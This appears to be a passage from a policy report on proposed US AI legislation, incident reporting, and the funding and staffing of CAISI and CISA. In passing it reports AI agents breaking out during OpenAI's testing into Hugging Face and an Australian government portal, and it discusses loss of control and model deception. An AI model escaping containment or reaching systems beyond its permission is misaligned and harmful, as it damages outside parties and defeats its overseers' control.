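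A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The fine for a report 30 days late could reach $30 million. The definition of an incident includes loss of control of a model but does not define that term. If loss of control includes agents taking over a shared service inside the company, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by July 10 at the latest, a day before its agents entered Hugging Face. If it covers only agents that reach outsiders, the deadline would have fallen about two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and the bill would have changed little.

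The bill would do much less about malicious use. Apart from stolen model weights and failures of a developer's own control, an incident counts only if it causes a catastrophe as the bill defines it, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The 2025 espionage campaign would almost certainly not have qualified, because people directed it, nobody stole the model, and Anthropic reported no harm on that scale. Anthropic disclosed the campaign voluntarily, and the bill would not require another developer to disclose a similar one.

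LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published only an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** and are still asking for comments. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Johnson adds that companies would have to disclose how they use AI to automate their own research. The announcement doesn't name an enforcing agency or give the size of the penalties, so it is too early to compare the bill's force with the FRONTIER Act's.

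With Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, Senator Josh Hawley has proposed permanent testing of advanced AI systems. Every developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part in an Energy Department program (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A system could not go on the market until it met the bill's criteria (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Tests would include red-team attacks and third-party evaluations. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also presents the program as a way to collect evidence for later laws.

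This would address Representative Magaziner's June complaint that nothing forces a company to hold back a dangerous model, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing.

Hawley's bill with Democrat Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the two bills would set back American AI and the economy.

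Hawley has also suggested amending the CFAA to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone. That would fill the gap in the law, but if developers could be prosecuted for accidents in safety tests, their lawyers might advise them to test less and keep fewer written records. A civil duty to contain agents and report escapes would address the same conduct with less risk of discouraging testing and record-keeping.

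Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill covers companies with $500 million in revenue or models that used $100 million of computing power. A company could owe $20 million a day, or $500 million after 25 days.

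A legal duty to have an off switch would not have helped in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not realize in time that it needed to. It also would not cover open-weight models that criminals have already downloaded.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

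### The fight over state laws

Some members of both parties want federal rules for frontier AI, but they disagree about what should happen to state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law helps only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. House Democrat Scott Peters also praised the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to 50 sets of rules, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

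Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Senate leaders in September to set a federal minimum and let states go further. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors agree. If a federal law overrides state laws and turns out to be weak or slow, nobody else can fill the gap until Congress acts again.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new legislation have a good argument that rules take too long to write. Burlison estimated that a regulation takes two to three years to develop, and that the technology would look entirely different by then. A general duty of reasonable care does not become outdated in the same way, because a court can ask in any year what a sensible developer would have done. The duty also applies to every company, however small.

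Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models below that threshold, the law would not cover them until Congress amended it. This could happen soon, because cheap models have already become much better at hacking.

But lawsuits are slow too, and they begin only after someone has suffered harm and found out who caused it. The Australian government did not hear about the OpenAI agent in its statistics portal for almost three months. Victims cannot sue, and the FTC cannot investigate, until they hear of an incident. Senator Andy Kim warned in September that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

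The case for mandatory reporting is therefore stronger than the case for relying on existing law alone, even for people who share Chilson's preference for courts and the FTC, because both need facts that developers now control. A reporting duty should cover serious malicious use as well as loss of control, which the FRONTIER Act mostly does not do.

Mandatory testing before release is harder to judge. It would stop a reckless American company from skipping tests that its competitors accept, but it would do little about foreign open-weight models or agents that escape during a test. Its value would also depend on whether the Energy Department or another agency had enough skilled staff to avoid long delays. Neither reform would add much to the CFAA against ordinary criminals who use agents.

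### After the November elections

Opposition to AI was prominent in both parties during the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Johnson, House Democrats at the December hearing promised investigations of AI companies and new rules from January. A committee's majority can subpoena documents and testimony, so an executive could not decline as easily as Altman did in September.

Congress will still find it harder to pass a law than to investigate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, can veto those that pass. Sponsors who cannot get a separate vote often try to attach their proposals to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to that act in late 2025.

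The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley bills and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce their bills and start over in committee. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet introduced a bill, so they would lose little progress.

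## How research findings reach Congress and the agencies

Members of Congress who reintroduce the AI bills in January will mostly rely on others to read the research, because few congressional offices employ anyone who could tell a well-designed hacking test from a poor one. Congress's own research agencies, expert panels, visiting fellows and technical staff in the executive branch do much of this reading.

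### The people and reports in between

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions in confidence and publishes briefs. It lays out options without recommending any. In July 2026 it published a brief on Executive Order 14409.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Unlike the Research Service, it recommends changes and checks whether agencies make them. In December 2024, GAO reviewed the first assessments of AI risk that federal agencies had written for critical infrastructure sectors. No assessment fully measured risk by combining the probability of an event with the harm it would do, so nobody could use them to decide which dangers to address first. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its instructions to the agencies, and the department agreed.

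The House's AI task force had 12 members from each party. Its December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from national security to farming. The two chairmen, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which both deal with loss of control over AI models. Months of briefings may have influenced the chairmen more than the report did, although the events of 2026 were a more immediate reason for both bills.

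The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues reaches US policymakers less directly. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report does not list the United States among them. It makes no policy recommendations but describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Cyber risk is a good example, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after the report came out.

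The Singapore Consensus, a companion effort, comes closer to advice by listing the research on cyber misuse that experts consider most urgent (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The priorities are harder tests of hacking ability, tests of what open-weight models can do after someone retrains them for harm, faster repair of vulnerabilities, and shared reporting of serious incidents. Chris Meserole, who sits on the steering committee, testified to a House subcommittee a month before the document appeared. A witness like him can bring such priorities to members who will never read the document.

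Fellowships put scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run one since 1973, and TechCongress places people with technology backgrounds. Fellows help write bills and hearing questions, but the finished work carries the member's name, so outsiders can rarely trace a provision on AI hacking to a fellow. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI policy in Senate offices. Firms with a large stake in AI law were therefore helping to supply Congress with expertise, though this doesn't prove that the fellows favored them.

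Agencies can also hire researchers or borrow them from universities and other employers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center's technical staff is widely considered among the strongest in Washington. But in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His removal may discourage other researchers from leaving well-paid jobs for the government.

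Some findings reach legislators almost directly. In June, Senator Budd's office cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models in a letter to two White House officials. Budd argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and asked the officials to let CAISI keep publishing. The reports were public and fairly short, and they supported an argument he already wanted to make. A finding that an American model was dangerous might have reached legislators less easily.

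### The Research Service's brief on the executive order

The Congressional Research Service published its brief on July 9, 2026, five weeks after President Trump signed the order. Most of the brief explains the order in plain terms. It lists nine tasks with the responsible agencies and deadlines, which is useful to staff who have little time to prepare for a hearing.

The brief draws almost entirely on legal and administrative sources: the order itself, Biden's revoked 2023 order, NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a White House policy framework from March 2026, and two legislative proposals. It also covers a presidential memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order, directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to help companies protect their data centers.

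The Research Service raises several matters for Congress to consider:

- whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests of some models before release;
- whether the order leaves too much open, including the definition of a covered model, the source of the money and each agency's role in testing;
- how testing compares with stronger government direction, and how the order that made Anthropic suspend access to a model might affect other companies' willingness to cooperate;
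- whether to oversee the work on data center security.

These are sensible questions, but the brief gives a member little help in answering them. It includes no test results and does not name Mythos, although British testers had published detailed results on that model in April and May. It warns that the review period may be too short but gives no evidence on how long a test takes. It does not discuss open-weight models or the staffing of the agencies that must carry out the order.

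The brief does not report whether agencies had finished five of the listed tasks, which had fallen due a week earlier. It also omits two earlier developments, CISA's June patching directive and CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website in May without explanation, which may have made them easier to miss.

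This is partly because the brief belongs to a series of roughly two-page introductions, and members can ask the analysts for a longer confidential memo. Neutrality also matters to an agency that serves both parties, but it could report what testers measured, and how uncertain the results were, without taking a side. For example, two sentences on how much the Illinois results depended on the test setup would help a member understand why the details of the NSA's classified benchmark matter.

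### What studies of lawmakers have found

Researchers have run few experiments on how Congress uses evidence. In one of the best, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues at Penn State randomly divided about 100 congressional offices into two groups. One group got help from a program that matched offices with researchers on child and family policy. Afterward, those offices valued research more for understanding problems, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The study measured the wording of bills, not whether they led to better laws.

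A larger experiment by Jonas Hjort and colleagues (also 2021) involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors who learned about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes were 10 percentage points more likely to have their towns send such letters. So evidence can change what officials do when the policy is cheap, proven and within their power.

Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) traced citations of scientific papers in documents from congressional committees and think tanks between 1995 and 2021. Committee documents were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee as when Republicans did, and the two sides mostly cited different papers.

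These results carry over to AI only in part. Research on families has built up over decades, while a test of an AI model's hacking ability can go out of date in months. No measure against AI misuse is as well proven as a reminder letter. A mayor can also order letters sent, while a House member has only one of 435 votes. The partisan gap may be narrower for AI. The Republican-controlled House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to write CAISI into law. Citation counts would miss much of the evidence on AI, because developers and government testers often publish it on their own websites rather than in journals.

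The Penn State result is probably the most useful of the three. It suggests that regular contact with researchers helps, and Congress could arrange such contact on AI at fairly low cost. But taking part requires staff time, and the agencies with the most relevant knowledge are short-staffed.

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The congressional explanation of the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings its yearly total to about $15 million.

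The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Some of the other proposals are above its estimate for a minimal center, and others are below it.

| Proposal for CAISI | Amount per year | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to write CAISI into law | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Passed committee in June 2026 |
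| IFP's minimal center | $26 million | Estimate |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress |
| IFP's fully equipped center | $84 million | Estimate |
| Obernolte's amendment to the House bill | $100 million | Offered and withdrawn |

The House bill would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing a cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew that amendment too because nobody yet knew the right number. The 2027 budget is still unsettled. A temporary spending law expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations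 Bills*.

The administration's request would pay for 34 new AI positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. CAISI does not seem to publish its current number of staff, but the $15 million budget sets a rough limit. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or contractors.

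CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times its money and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, which counts the loan in CAISI's budget. ABC News left out the loan and put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned as director in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described his appointment as temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The department still had not named one by November.

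### The cuts at CISA

CISA is far larger and has lost far more staff. In April 2025 its managers were preparing to remove about 1,300 people, including roughly half of the full-time staff, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). By August 2026, nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

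The administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by about $495 million, to roughly $2.4 billion. House appropriators proposed a smaller cut, to about $2.7 billion.

CISA's last Senate-confirmed director, Jen Easterly, left in January 2025, and Nick Andersen was acting director in September 2026. In June, a senior official's move to the National Cyber Director's office set off further internal changes, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

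The agency is now rebuilding. Andersen planned to hire about 300 people, and by September roughly 250 candidates were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even 300 hires would replace less than a third of those who left. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that lawmakers and outside experts doubt the agency can recover.

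Congress does not know what CISA's workforce cuts have done. In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to find out, according to *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026). Greig reports that they also wanted to know how CISA had replaced the knowledge that departing employees took with them. One of those employees was David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware.

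### What the shortages mean for checking research

A developer's test report is quick to read, but checking it can mean reading hundreds of pages of an agent's written reasoning. IFP estimates the staff cost of monitoring AI progress and running tests at $13.7 million a year, nearly CAISI's whole budget. The estimate deserves some caution because the think tank wants a bigger CAISI, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told the House in July that the center could use more resources. He said people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector and suggested hiring them for limited "tours of duty".

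A small center has to choose between testing a new model, writing up the results for non-specialist officials, and answering Congress's questions. According to IFP, policymakers get infrequent briefings that are "high-level and sanitized". Borrowed staff can help for a year or two, but they take much of their knowledge with them when they leave.

CISA has difficulty turning findings into advice for hospitals and utilities. Weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the agency still had no access to the model. Its risk analysis center was among the offices officials expected to shrink in 2025. An agency in that position can pass on a developer's warning but do little to check it.

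More staff would not guarantee more influence, though. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration took Mythos and Fable offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. Nobody was required to take the results into account, and Transformer found that they seemed to have little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

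The British institute has no regulatory power either, yet it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models and credit CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the lack of credit is weak evidence about the quality of its work. But a congressional aide who reads the companies' reports will learn more from British testers than from American ones.

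### Developers as the main source

AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models. Anthropic supplied nearly everything the public knows about the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI chose who could investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies for their statement that attackers now use AI in real operations.

A company may hide bad news or exaggerate what its model can do, and the problems with outside assessments are less visible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these assessments use only public information and products. When a company grants deeper access, it does so under a private contract and can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. A reader in Congress cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative result.

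Companies can reply that nobody else has the evidence. Only Anthropic could see what the GTG-1002 group typed into Claude, and without its account, Congress would have had almost no evidence. Outsiders have also confirmed some of the most important claims, including Anthropic's warning about Mythos, which the British institute's tests supported. This is a fair defense of using developers' evidence, but it is stronger for claims about a model's abilities, which others can test, than for claims about misuse or accidents, where only the company has the logs.

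Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits for those cases. Like financial auditors, the auditors would see confidential material, including training records and interviews with staff, and publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody can do that yet. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a developer, and a separate body would check their work.

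Audits would be a real improvement, although the developer would often still pay the auditor. Brundage's organization, AVERI, exists to promote such audits, so Congress should also hear from people with no stake in the idea. For now, a staff member reading any company report can ask who chose the test, who could see the raw records, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result.

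### Results that outsiders cannot see

The NSA has no product to sell, but its benchmark is classified, so outside researchers cannot examine it, and most members of Congress and their staff will never see the scores.

Congress and cleared experts can check an agency's results without publication, as defenders of secrecy can argue, but they need that agency's cooperation and can tell the public very little. Members of the intelligence committees can ask for classified results, GAO has auditors with security clearances, and cleared scientists at federally funded research centers could repeat some of the tests.

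Public tests of the same models would provide a partial check on the NSA's designations. If a model did very well on the British institute's simulated networks but the NSA did not designate it as covered, the intelligence committees could ask the agency why. This would work best if the administration let CAISI publish results on American models too.

The administration's April budget request included about $5 million for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", as the House Science Committee noted. Congress could approve that money on the condition that CAISI publish an unclassified summary of each test and briefly explain anything it withholds.
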